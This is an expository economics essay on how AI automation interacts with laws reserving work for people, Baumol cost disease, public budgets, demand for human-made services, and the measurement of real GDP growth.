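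Building limits directly cap the number of new homes. If a city permits only 1,000 a year, robots that halve construction costs won't increase that number. Buyers will still bid as much as before, so most of the saving will go to whoever owns land with a permit.

### Three laws and the tasks they reserve

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. These professionals may not let AI communicate with clients therapeutically, make independent therapeutic decisions, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may handle scheduling, billing and therapy notes, and may draft treatment plans if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each.

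The California law SB 1120 covers health insurers' decisions about which treatments to pay for. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) states that under the law, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine whether care is medically necessary. Insurers can use software in the review, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The law took effect in January 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*.

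California also requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a qualified person (Assembly Committee on Higher Education, *SB 928*, 2026). A bill extending the rule to California State University became law in August 2026 (CalMatters Digital Democracy, *SB 928*, 2026). The law covers professors, lecturers, librarians, counselors and coaches, and explicitly lets them use AI tools. The original community college bill did not address AI for grading or tutoring (Government Technology, *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI*).

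These laws differ greatly in how much labor they allow AI to save. The college rule requires one person per course but sets no maximum number of students. If AI did the tutoring and grading, a class could grow from 30 students to 300, and teaching labor per student would fall by 90 percent. A union contract or another rule could prevent this by limiting class sizes. The Illinois law is much closer to a staffing ratio. If a therapist spends 50 minutes with each client and 25 minutes on notes and billing, AI can raise the number of clients by at most half.

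A strict rule can hold back the whole economy only if people lack good substitutes for what it restricts. The Illinois law exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. If many people found these an adequate replacement, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between therapy and its alternatives would be high, and the reserved task would be less of a weak link.

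### Cost disease or bad rules?

American spending per school student rose from $2,311 in 1950 to $12,673 in 2013, adjusted for inflation. Health spending per person rose almost ninefold between 1960 and 2016. In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2019) attribute most of these increases to cost disease and reject several popular explanations based on waste.

They mainly argue that waste can explain why costs are high but not why they have kept rising for so long. They agree that American health care is wasteful. Each office-based physician, for example, needs 2.2 administrative workers, twice as many as in Canada. But if administration had been 10 percent of health costs in 1950 and had caused most of the growth since, it would now have to be 82 percent of the total, even with all other costs doubling. In public higher education, administration's share of spending stayed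 near 16 percent from 1980 to 2014. Malpractice payments are only 0.12 percent of health spending, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that broad reform of malpractice law would save about 0.5 percent.

The cost of skilled labor explains much more. Spending per teacher rose 2.6-fold between 1950 and 2013, and schools also hired more teachers per student. Physicians' real incomes have tripled since 1960 and the number of physicians per person has more than doubled, so the total cost of physicians has risen about sixfold. Helland and Tabarrok add that higher costs alone should have led Americans to buy less education and health care, but they bought more. Cost disease can explain this, because the productivity growth that makes services relatively expensive also makes people richer.

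The economist Bryan Caplan accepts these facts but disputes the interpretation. In Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, he argues that government spending greatly amplified cost disease by increasing demand for teachers and medical workers. In *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, Kling proposes that governments subsidized demand while restricting supply. A subsidy raises both the price and the quantity sold, so the growth in purchases doesn't prove that cost disease explains the higher prices.

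Helland and Tabarrok also point out that costs have risen at similar rates in public schools, which face little competition, and in colleges, which compete for students. Caplan (2019), in *Gratis and Extravagance*, replies that nearly all public and private schools are nonprofits, whose managers have little incentive to cut costs. But Helland and Tabarrok found rising costs in for-profit schools too. Kling concedes that health spending has risen at the same rate in most developed countries, which is also a difficulty for the policy explanation. He notes, however, that patients in most of these countries pay little out of pocket, so their policies may be more alike than they seem.

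The pay data don't fit either side perfectly. In Baumol's model, pay in the slow sector rises only as fast as pay elsewhere, but physicians' incomes tripled while the average American income rose by half. Helland and Tabarrok respond that skilled labor became more valuable throughout the economy. Dentists' and lawyers' incomes only doubled, though, so this doesn't fully explain the rise in physicians' pay. Limits on the number of doctors could have contributed, but nurses' incomes also tripled, which suggests that strong demand for medical workers mattered at least as much.

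Some rules can also raise costs steadily, which makes them an exception to the argument that waste can't explain steady growth. Suppose a law requires an hour of human work that a machine could do for $5. At a wage of $40, the law adds $35 to the cost. If the wage doubles and the machine's price stays the same, the law adds $75, even though it hasn't changed. Such a rule produces cost disease, and in price and productivity data the service looks the same as one that technology can't improve. No machine could have run a classroom in 1980, so rules like this probably explain little of the past increase in costs. They could explain much more of any future increase if AI can do the work.

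### Automation and public budgets

Helland and Tabarrok emphasize that a service can become more expensive and more affordable at the same time, because cost disease comes with rising incomes. The affordability of publicly funded services also depends on whether tax revenue grows as fast as the economy.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, by Spencer Bastani and three colleagues, examines this question for the 27 countries of the European Union. Their model has a market sector and a public-service sector, which covers public administration, defense, education, health and social work. In the 2023 data they use, machines do 54 percent of the tasks in the market sector and 22 percent in public services. In the model, each newly automated task initially costs 20 percent less than before, the workforce is fixed and fully employed, and firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed world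 price.

Public services make up 18.3 percent of value added, which is the value of output minus the materials and services that producers buy. Governments take 37 percent of labor income in tax but only 19.6 percent of capital income, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. There is also a 19.6 percent tax on private consumption. With all changes measured in percentage points of value added, the deficit changes as follows:

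change in deficit = 1.196 × change in public services' share − 0.174 × change in labor's share.

The factor 1.196 is above one because a shift from private consumption to public services both raises spending and loses consumption tax.

In the benchmark scenario, the automated share of tasks rises by 5 points in the market sector and 2.5 points in public services. Labor's share of income falls by about 4.5 points, which lowers tax revenue by 0.79 points. Wages rise by 2.8 percent, and public services become 1.5 percent more expensive relative to market goods. The elasticity of substitution between public services and private consumption, σ, is 0.67, so the higher price raises public services' share of spending, but by less than 0.1 point. This Baumol effect adds only 0.09 points to the deficit. In total, the deficit rises by 0.87 points (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding), even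 though output grows by 12 percent.

That result assumes public services grow with demand, by about 11 percent. If governments instead hold services fixed in real terms, output grows by 14 percent and services' share of the economy falls by about 2 points. The saving exceeds the lost tax revenue, so the deficit shrinks by 1.54 points. But private consumption grows by 17 percent while schools and hospitals provide no more than before. Public services could grow by 7.3 percent without changing the deficit.

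| Scenario | Change in deficit if services follow demand | Change in deficit if services are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Market +5, public services +2.5 (benchmark) | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Market +5, public services 0 | +0.83 | −1.29 |
| Market +5, public services +5 | +0.92 | −1.78 |
| Market +10, public services +10 | +1.85 | −3.55 |
| Benchmark, with the capital stock fixed | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Benchmark, with foreigners owning all new capital and paying tax at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |
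| Benchmark, with foreigners owning all new capital and paying tax where it is used | +0.8 | +0.2 |

*Percentage points of value added. A positive number means a larger deficit.*

The Baumol effect is small here because most of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Capital income rises by 23 percent, so wages, which drive cost disease, rise much less than output. The shock is also modest and happens only once. If public services became 50 percent more expensive relative to market goods, instead of 1.5 percent, their share of value added would rise from 18.3 to 20.4 percent under the same equations, and the deficit would increase by 2.5 points. The finding is therefore weak evidence about an economy in which market productivity grows faster than public-service productivity for decades.

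Bastani and colleagues also assume that people don't want to spend a larger share of their income on public services as they get richer. If people do, as many economists believe about health care, public spending would rise by more. If AI made market workers more productive instead of replacing them, wages would rise without the shift of income toward capital, and cost disease would account for the whole increase in the deficit.

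Automating public services doesn't help the budget if the government expands them to meet demand. Automation makes services cheaper, but it also makes the country richer, so people want more of them. All the extra income goes to capital, which is taxed less. As a result, the deficit grows slightly more when public services automate as fast as the market sector than when they don't automate. The government would then have no budgetary reason to repeal rules that reserve public-service jobs for people, although repeal would raise output growth from 11 to 13.5 percent. If the government held services fixed, repeal would save it about half a point.

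Pensions and other cash benefits could reverse the overall result. They amount to 17.6 percent of value added, and the headline figures assume that they grow as fast as the economy. If they grew only as fast as wages, their share would fall by 1.5 points, and if they grew only as fast as prices, it would fall by 2.0 points. Either fall would more than offset the 0.87-point increase, but benefits would then grow by at most 2.8 percent while the economy grew by about 12 percent. The model leaves out unemployment, which would increase the deficit.

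How much the deficit rises also depends on each country's tax system. When services follow demand, it rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap between labor and capital tax rates is about 7 percentage points, and by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where the gap is 29. For the EU as a whole, the model's equations imply that raising the capital tax rate from 19.6 to about 21.3 percent would offset the rise in the deficit. This estimate is optimistic because the model assumes that taxes don't discourage investment.

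### Will the rules last?

As a reserved task becomes more expensive, the public gains more from changing the rule that reserves it. Such reform has precedents. Helland and Tabarrok note that air travel became cheaper, especially after the United States deregulated it in the late 1970s. Schools have also hired cheaper staff to work alongside teachers. They employed almost no instructional aides in 1970, but about one for every five teachers by 2015.

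Governments can also respond to rising costs by charging users a larger share. Students at American public colleges paid about half of the cost of their education in 2000 and nearly three quarters in 2015. This relieves the public budget but does not make teaching more productive.

People whose jobs a rule protects have strong reasons to defend it, and they helped write several of the recent laws. The California Faculty Association and the state labor federation sponsored the university bill, which passed the state senate 37–0 and had no registered opposition when an assembly committee considered it in June 2026. FACCC, which represents community college faculty, sponsored the earlier rule. The California Medical Association sponsored the insurance law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024). The Illinois law aims in part to protect the jobs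 of thousands of mental health providers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). These laws may still protect patients and students, but organized groups would resist repeal.

California added more rules in September 2026. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists laws that stop employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire workers, and stop lawyers from fully handing over core work such as drafting briefs. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, after telling Governor Gavin Newsom that the outcome would affect their support for a presidential run. Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. So far, the trend in California is toward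 more protection, but the laws are too new for their costs to have built up, so they provide little evidence about whether such rules can survive for decades.

Public distrust of AI may also help preserve laws that require human involvement. California State University's 2026 survey, which drew more than 94,000 responses from students and staff, found widespread use of AI along with concern about job security and academic integrity. The university nevertheless extended its ChatGPT contract for three years at $13 million a year. People who like AI as an assistant may still want a person to be responsible, and most of the new laws allow this arrangement. Much of the work can be automated without repealing these laws, because the human part of a task can shrink to a brief review.

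Rapid growth would strengthen both the case for relaxing rules that require human work and the opposition to relaxing them. If wages rose by 10 percent a year, the cost of an hour of legally required human work would double about every seven years. But the protected jobs would also become more valuable to the people who held them, particularly if machines had taken over most other jobs.

International competition is likely to weaken rules mainly in industries that trade across borders. A software company that must employ people for work its foreign rivals automate will lose customers, while a primary school or a hospital ward will lose very few. The Illinois law also covers therapy offered over the internet to people in the state, so providers can't avoid it by moving abroad. Health spending has grown similarly across rich countries, which suggests that competition between them has done little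 to restrain it so far. Another country's success with looser rules may put more pressure on governments than lost trade does. If one country allowed AI to practice medicine and achieved good results at a fraction of the cost, voters elsewhere would have reason to question their own rules.

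## Services people want from other people

Some work may stay with people even where no law reserves it for them, because customers want a person to do it. A patient may want to hear bad news from a doctor even if software made the diagnosis, and few tennis fans would pay to watch two robots play. Better machines can't make such services cheaper by replacing the person, because that would change what the customer is buying. If people came to spend most of their income on these services, growth in real GDP would slow toward the rate at which people improve at providing them.

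### Reasons to want a person

A customer may prefer a person because machines still do the job worse, but that reason disappears as machines improve. Two other reasons could remain even if machines match human performance. The buyer may value a person's presence or authorship, as when a grieving family wants a priest at a funeral, or a collector wants a picture because a particular artist painted it. Human effort may also be the product itself, as in sport.

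Chess is the clearest example, because machines have long been better at it than people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, yet in 2022 the game was more popular than at any time since 1972, according to a newspaper report quoted in Susskind's *What will remain for people to do*. Susskind's explanation is that spectators enjoy watching people push their limits, so they don't mind that a computer would have found a better move.

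In most other examples, a preference for human service is only one possible explanation. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay by the economist Adam Ozimek, points out that restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. Diners may well enjoy a waiter's attention, but waiters also carry plates, which tablets can't do. *What will be scarce?*, by the economist Alex Imas, cites Starbucks, which has reversed its push to automate its cafes and is hiring more baristas per store. Starbucks also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so any increase in business may not be due to the baristas alone.

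### When human services would dominate spending

Human services, like services in general, can take a growing share of spending as their relative price rises, provided σ between them and automated goods is below one. Their share can also grow as people get richer, if they are luxuries. A luxury has an income elasticity above one, so a 1 percent rise in income raises purchases by more than 1 percent at unchanged prices. Ozimek claims only that the human touch is a "normal good", meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer. This weaker condition is compatible with a falling share of spending.

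Suppose a household must spend $20,000 a year on necessities that machines produce, and spends 40 percent of any income above that on human services. With an income of $30,000, it spends $4,000 on these services, or 13 percent of its budget. If its income doubles and prices stay the same, it spends $16,000, or 27 percent. The example uses a demand formula that Wen, Yin and Wen (2026) developed in *New Demand Economics* to study how education changes what people buy. The last two columns of the table show the same household after human services become ten times as expensive relative to automated goods.

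| Household income | Share spent on human services, prices unchanged | Human services ten times as expensive, σ = 0.5 | Human services ten times as expensive, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 13% | 23% | 2% |
| $60,000 | 27% | 45% | 4% |
| $120,000 | 33% | 57% | 5% |
| $600,000 | 39% | 66% | 6% |
| unlimited | 40% | 68% | 6% |

*σ is the elasticity of substitution between human services and automated goods beyond the necessities.*

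Higher income alone can't raise the share spent on human services above 40 percent here, because necessities eventually become a negligible part of the budget and human services stop being a luxury. Income could raise the share further only if people kept treating these services as luxuries however rich they became. With σ below one, the effect of a rising price has no such ceiling, and the price probably would rise, because the supply of human hours is limited.

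Even a mild preference for human services can be enough. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. But people eventually tire of machine-made goods so quickly that each doubling of the quantity cuts the value of one more unit by more than half. If each person gets one unit of human services, these take 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

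Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of American GDP, though an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their income on singers. Human services also take up the customer's time, so if machine-made entertainment became good enough, people might turn down even a free evening at the theater.

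Imas describes a much broader category, the relational sector, which includes education, care, hospitality and therapy. He puts its American workforce at nearly 50 million. He notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. In a comment under the essay, Trammell replies that comparing rich and poor at one date holds the list of available goods fixed. He adds that the rich have spent more on human performers since the Dark Ages, and society has become hundreds of times richer, but the share of spending on performers is still close to zero.

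Trammell's reply is persuasive about performers but less so about teaching and nursing, which have taken a growing share of spending. But schools and hospitals employ people today largely because machines can't do the work, so the size of these sectors is weak evidence of what customers would pay for a person once machines could do the work equally well.

### What buyers pay for a human maker

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human creative work. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* describes 16 experiments in which readers consistently valued creative writing less when a label attributed it to AI. In an exercise described by Columbia Business School, participants valued AI-labeled art 62 percent less than art labeled as human-made, but the human label added value only when participants saw the work alongside AI-labeled art.

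The preference often weakens when people make real choices. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story and told them that either a person or an AI had written it. Readers rated the story lower when they thought an AI was the author, but they were willing to pay just as much money, and do just as much work, to finish it. Many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are", the two researchers wrote in an article quoted by Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*

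Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market with 1,025 participants across three studies. In the first study, 296 people each designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, then bid real money to play games from the same market, some of which came from an AI that had written its own instructions. Buyers offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the human-designed ones, even though only the human designers could test and revise their games. Games by 180 creative professionals also sold for less than the AI's, though the gap was smaller.

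The researchers told some buyers who had designed each game. The AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference. Without labels, buyers couldn't tell the games apart. On average, they gave the AI's games a 59 percent chance of being human-designed and the human-designed games a 58 percent chance.

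This is good evidence against a general preference for human work, but the product was unusual. People played each game for about a minute and knew nothing about the designer, and an AI had written the code for every game. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that the result may not extend to music or books, where stars dominate, or to markets where buyers and producers know each other.

A preference for human work is easier to find when the product is unique. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints and found that being the only copy raised a print's value by 44 percent if a person had made it, but by only 21 percent if AI had been involved. (Imas later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that being the only copy made no difference for the AI prints, which doesn't match the 21 percent.) People may therefore pay for a connection with a particular artist, but most of what they buy is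 mass-produced.

Buyers can also prefer AI work without knowing it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to identify which of 50 pictures were human-made. The median score was 60 percent, and the two most popular pictures were both AI-generated. Among the people who most disliked AI art, 47 percent of those who chose a favorite and judged its origin had picked an AI picture. People were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favorite. The participants were readers of one blog, so the percentages may not apply to the public. Still, the result suggests that many people who care about human authorship can't act on that preference without a reliable label.

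Live music has survived 130 years of commercial recordings. According to Ozimek, the United States has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, the most since 1850. But a reader of the essay points out that the number of musicians has grown about 2.5-fold since 1900, while the population has grown more than 4.5-fold. Musicians per person have therefore fallen by almost half, even though incomes rose enormously over the same period.

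### Proving that a person did the work

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) distinguishes three types of work that people might value for its human origin.

| Type of work | Examples | What the buyer pays for | What the buyer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational presence | Therapy, care, tutoring | Attention from someone who chooses to give it | Whether a person really took part |
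| Aesthetic provenance | Handmade ceramics, bespoke tailoring | The object's human origin | Whether the seller's claim is true |
| Accountability | Law, medicine, engineering | Someone who answers for mistakes | Who bears the legal and professional risk |

Much of this work will involve AI, so McGurk and Khachaturov propose a test called "constitutive human presence". Work passes if the person's judgment, attention, authorship or responsibility is part of what the customer is buying. A lawyer who drafts a contract with AI can pass if the client is paying for the lawyer's judgment and liability. A potter who sells machine-made cups as handmade fails, because the buyer was paying for the handwork.

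Buyers need verification when they can't tell whether a person did the work, which is true of a book but not of table service. McGurk and Khachaturov expect wealthy buyers to rely at first on makers they know or commission directly. They expect certifiers, labels and trusted brokers to take over as imitations improve and the market grows. Certification has fixed costs, so it is worthwhile only in a large enough market. It also requires buyers to agree on which certificates to trust. Existing technical standards can record a file's history and any use of AI, but not how much the person's judgment mattered. Recording that in detail could require intrusive monitoring of workers.

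A certificate is worth paying for only if buyers care about what it certifies. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, truthful labels didn't change what people paid, so a certificate that a product was human-made would have been worthless. McGurk and Khachaturov predict that human work will sometimes become a status symbol that people want more as its price rises, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically documented such demand. They also warn that the premium for human work could be high but support few jobs. The premium for accountability depends largely on law, so it could shrink if governments let companies take responsibility for an AI's decisions.

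### Can enough computing replace the human touch?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the human touch will prevent automation. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether anyone would keep sick children from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In his model, a preference for people only increases the amount of computing needed to replace them. Replacement is always possible, though a firm may keep a human worker because the computing would cost too much.

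The example of the sick child is convincing because the parents want their child to recover. They may also want a nurse to hold the child's hand, but the hospital can provide that while a machine treats the child. Therapy is less clear-cut. A patient who wants relief from panic attacks would probably choose whichever therapist works better, human or AI, but one who wants to be understood by another person can't get that from an AI, however well it performs.

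More computing can't replace a particular person who is part of what the customer buys. It can't turn a copy into a picture that a famous artist painted, or a robot's sprint into a human record. Ozimek mentions a supposed Picasso that sold for $2 million before it turned out to be a forgery. The owner was unhappy even though it was a perfect visual replica. Replacing the person in such cases would take an infinite amount of computing, which violates Restrepo's assumption that the amount is finite.

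Status goods are a weaker case for human work than they first appear, because people can want things that others can't have without wanting human work. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that some randomly chosen people couldn't get it. A private concert is exclusive because a musician can't be in two places at once, but a plot on the beach is exclusive too. The very rich can also compete for status by owning sports teams or rocket companies, as Trammell points out, or by having the largest fortune.

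Machines could also win customers from human services by offering something different that people prefer. Trammell compares human work to Coca-Cola, which no other drink exactly matches. The original version's share of American soda sales has still fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today, because companies kept inventing other drinks. Trammell allows that sport may be an exception, since it is hard to imagine people ever paying more to watch robots play football than to watch humans.

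Whether irreplaceable human work limits growth depends on how much people want it. Restrepo suggests that arts, crafts and hospitality may be supplementary tasks, meaning that the economy can grow without more of them and their price doesn't rise without limit. He thinks hospitality and live performance could well remain human, so in his model human services can survive without holding back growth. They would hold it back only if people had so little use for more automated goods that they kept bidding up the price of human time, as in Trammell's formula.

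### Would the preference last?

Customers' preference for human providers could weaken as AI improves. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, argues that customers who insist on a person will have to give up more and more quality. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which might remain human long after machines could do them as well or better. Keeping people in these jobs might become untenable once machines were clearly superior. Customers might also be unable to tell the difference, since a robot priest could make occasional mistakes to pass as human. A law requiring robots to identify themselves would prevent that deception, but it would not remove the pressure to replace people with clearly superior machines.

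No adult today grew up with AI that could match people at most work, so the evidence about future generations is indirect. Researchers writing in Scientific American tested reactions to AI art and concluded that moral resistance to it is learned rather than automatic. Children who grow up with AI might never learn it, or they might pick it up from their parents. The Columbia experiments suggest that the preference for human work could fade if people seldom saw human and AI work side by side. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people marked down artworks even when AI had only assisted a human artist. If nearly all artists came to use AI, few works would be made without it, and buyers would have to accept some AI assistance or do without.

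Habits could also reinforce themselves. In Wen and colleagues' model, producers get better at making whatever people buy, which lowers its price and, if σ is above one, attracts more spending. They don't apply the model to AI, but a generation that spent more on AI tutors and entertainers could make them better and cheaper for the next. Human services would benefit much less because they have less room for improvement.

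Some people already form emotional bonds with AI companions such as Replika. McGurk and Khachaturov argue that these companions mostly serve people who had no human company available, and that people will be less willing to accept a substitute for a human in professional care. That may be true of adults who already know what human care is like, but it is less certain for children whose first tutor or confidant is an AI.

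Chess is the best evidence that a preference for people can last. Players and fans born after 1997 have never lived in a time when the best player was human, and they still follow human champions. But in chess the human contest is the product, so its survival is weak evidence about whether people will want human teachers, nurses or therapists. In the interview with Patel, Imas said that economists lack the data to answer this, and proposed asking customers how much more they would pay to keep a person in one part of a service, such as a doctor who delivers the diagnosis. Researchers could ask this of 20-year-olds today and of 20-year-olds in 2046, to help separate the effect of growing up with AI from the effect of being young.

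## Prices, spending shares and measured growth

If machines do most work cheaply while some services still need people, scarce inputs and those services become more expensive relative to automated goods. An hour of pay buys more and more automated goods but about as much of another person's time as before. It may buy less of anything in fixed supply, such as land in a popular city. These prices set the weights in real GDP, so they affect measured growth.

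American prices have moved this way for decades. According to Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed*, college tuition has more than tripled since 1997, while television prices have fallen by 98 percent. Relative to televisions, tuition has become more than 150 times as expensive. (Statisticians treat a better screen at the same price as a price cut, so a set that cost $500 in 1997 doesn't have a $10 equivalent in the shops today.)

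### More expensive but easier to afford

Helland and Tabarrok point out that a service can become more expensive relative to goods and also more affordable. This is easiest to see with prices in hours of pay. Suppose a washing machine costs 40 hours of pay and a music lesson costs one. Factories then become ten times as productive, and wages rise in step, as in Baumol's model. The washing machine now costs four hours of pay, and the lesson still costs one. The lesson has become ten times as expensive relative to the machine but no harder to afford. If software also lets the teacher take two pupils at once, the lesson costs half an hour of pay, although its price relative to the machine is still five times what it was originally.

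Cheaper goods also free up income for services. Suppose a family earns 2,000 hours of pay a year and spends half on goods and half on services. If goods then cost a tenth as many hours of pay, the family can buy everything it bought before for 1,100 hours of pay and use the other 900 to buy 90 percent more services. All families can do this only if workers move from factories into services. Where supply can't grow, as with land, the extra spending just raises the price.

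The American record is less comforting than this example. *Service and goods prices since 2000*, a chart based on official data, shows that hospital and education prices have risen much faster than average wages. Slow productivity growth alone would have raised these prices only about as fast as wages. The rest of the increase must come from other causes, such as the faster pay growth and extra staff that Helland and Tabarrok describe, or from quality improvements that the price index misses.

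### A worked example

Suppose an economy produces one automated good and one service, and people initially spend half their income on each. Output of the good grows by 10 percent a year, output of the service never changes, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5. Each 1 percent rise in the ratio of goods to services then raises the relative price of the service by about 2 percent, so that price is proportional to the square of the good's quantity.

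After about 24 years, output of the good has risen tenfold, and the price of the service relative to the good has risen 100-fold. With ten times the quantity at a hundredth of the relative price, spending on the good is one tenth of spending on the service, so the good's share of total spending is 1/11. Since only the good is growing, measured growth is 10 percent multiplied by 1/11, or about 0.9 percent.

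| Years | Quantity of the good (start = 1) | Relative price of the service (start = 1) | Good's share of spending | Growth of real GDP | Real GDP (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 33% | 3.3% | 1.33 |
| 24 | 10 | 100 | 9% | 0.9% | 1.82 |
| 48 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.98 |

Output of the good grows by 10 percent in every year of the table, but measured growth slows because each increase is worth less to buyers than the one before. At σ = 1, growth would have stayed at 5 percent, as in the San Francisco Fed's economy of computers and oranges.

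With the older method of fixed prices, measured growth would depend heavily on which year's prices were used. Output after 24 years is 5.5 times its starting level at first-year prices, but only 9 percent above it at last-year prices. The current official method gives a rise of 82 percent.

The choice of base year matters just as much in real data. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that American growth in 1998 was 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. The United States stopped using fixed prices in 1996 because measured growth depends so heavily on the base year.

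Updating the prices means that the inflation-adjusted outputs of different industries no longer add up to real GDP, a drawback for anyone measuring AI's contribution. Whelan gives the example of an analyst who subtracts real computer output from real GDP for 1996 to 1998 and concludes that the rest of the economy grew by 2.1 percent a year, compared with 3.8 percent for the whole. The subtraction understates growth outside the computer industry. To measure the AI industry's size relative to the economy, an analyst should therefore compare spending in current dollars.

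### Slow growth after large gains

Coey argues that growth can stagnate in an economy that AI has already transformed and made much richer. Coey compares this with Nordhaus's work on lighting, which became vastly cheaper without adding much to measured GDP. On this view, forecasters should ask which sectors AI will improve, by how much, and how important those sectors are to people's lives, and treat whether growth eventually fades as a secondary question.

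Coey is right that gains can be large even when the growth rate is low, but they can also be small. In the worked example, people value a hundredfold increase in the automated good only as much as a 98 percent increase in both the good and the service. If the automated good had started with 95 percent of spending instead of half, real GDP could have risen 20-fold before growth faded. So two economies could both be growing by 0.1 percent a year even though one is twice as rich as before and the other is 20 times as rich.

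Real GDP measures the gain correctly in this example because of how people choose what to buy. Coey notes that adding up past growth isn't a reliable guide to living standards when spending patterns change as people get richer.

### When the order of progress matters

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains that for real GDP to work as a measure of prosperity, everyone must have the same preferences, and those preferences must be homothetic. This means that, at unchanged prices, budget shares don't change with income. Growth in real consumption then equals growth in an index of how well off people are, and it depends only on the quantities at the start and the end.

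Real preferences aren't like this, since a billionaire spends a smaller share of income on food than a poor person does. Without common, homothetic preferences, measured growth also depends on the order in which goods improve. Suppose people initially spend half their income on food and half on concerts, and the economy ends up with ten times as much of each. Food's share of spending stays the same as food becomes more plentiful, but it falls as concerts become more plentiful, reaching 1/11 once there are ten times as many concerts. Someone whose satisfaction is the logarithm of the quantity of food plus the number of concerts would spend this way.

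| Order of progress | Growth factor, first stage | Growth factor, second stage | Final real GDP (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food first, then concerts | 3.2 | 5.5 | 17.4 |
| Concerts first, then food | 5.5 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

The two economies start and end with the same goods, but measured growth is two and a half times as large in one as in the other. Food's growth counts for more when food improves first, because food still has half of spending then, whereas its share has already fallen to 1/11 if it improves second. Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, find the same problem when tastes change, as they did during the Covid-19 recession. Measured real consumption can then end up higher or lower than it started even if every price and quantity has returned to its original level.

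### Food and string quartets

New goods make the problem worse. In Trammell's main example, an economy at first produces only food, and food output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once people listen to a noticeable number of quartets, the number of performances grows by only 1 percent a year.

People can get only so much satisfaction in a day from either food or quartet performances, however much they consume. As food becomes plentiful, each extra meal adds less satisfaction, so the price of a meal falls relative to that of a performance, and the share of spending that goes to quartets rises toward 100 percent. Growth in real GDP falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent. Over 50 years, growth of 5 percent would multiply real GDP by 11.5, while growth of 1 percent would multiply it by 1.6. Yet people still have as much food as they would have had anyway, and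 they have music as well.

Suppose the quartets later disappear. People then eat the same food and hear no music, as if nobody had invented quartets. But real GDP is permanently lower than it would have been without the invention, because growth was slow while the quartets existed and their loss reduced it further.

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) presents a version in which workers divide their time between farming and music. They produce less food than they would have without quartets, but they are still better off because they chose to give up some food for music. Growth again falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent.

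The slowdown in both versions is ordinary cost disease, because Trammell's utility function behaves like one with σ below one when people already have a lot of both goods. The comparison with an economy that never invented the slow good is new. That economy grows faster and eventually has a much higher real GDP, even though its people are worse off.

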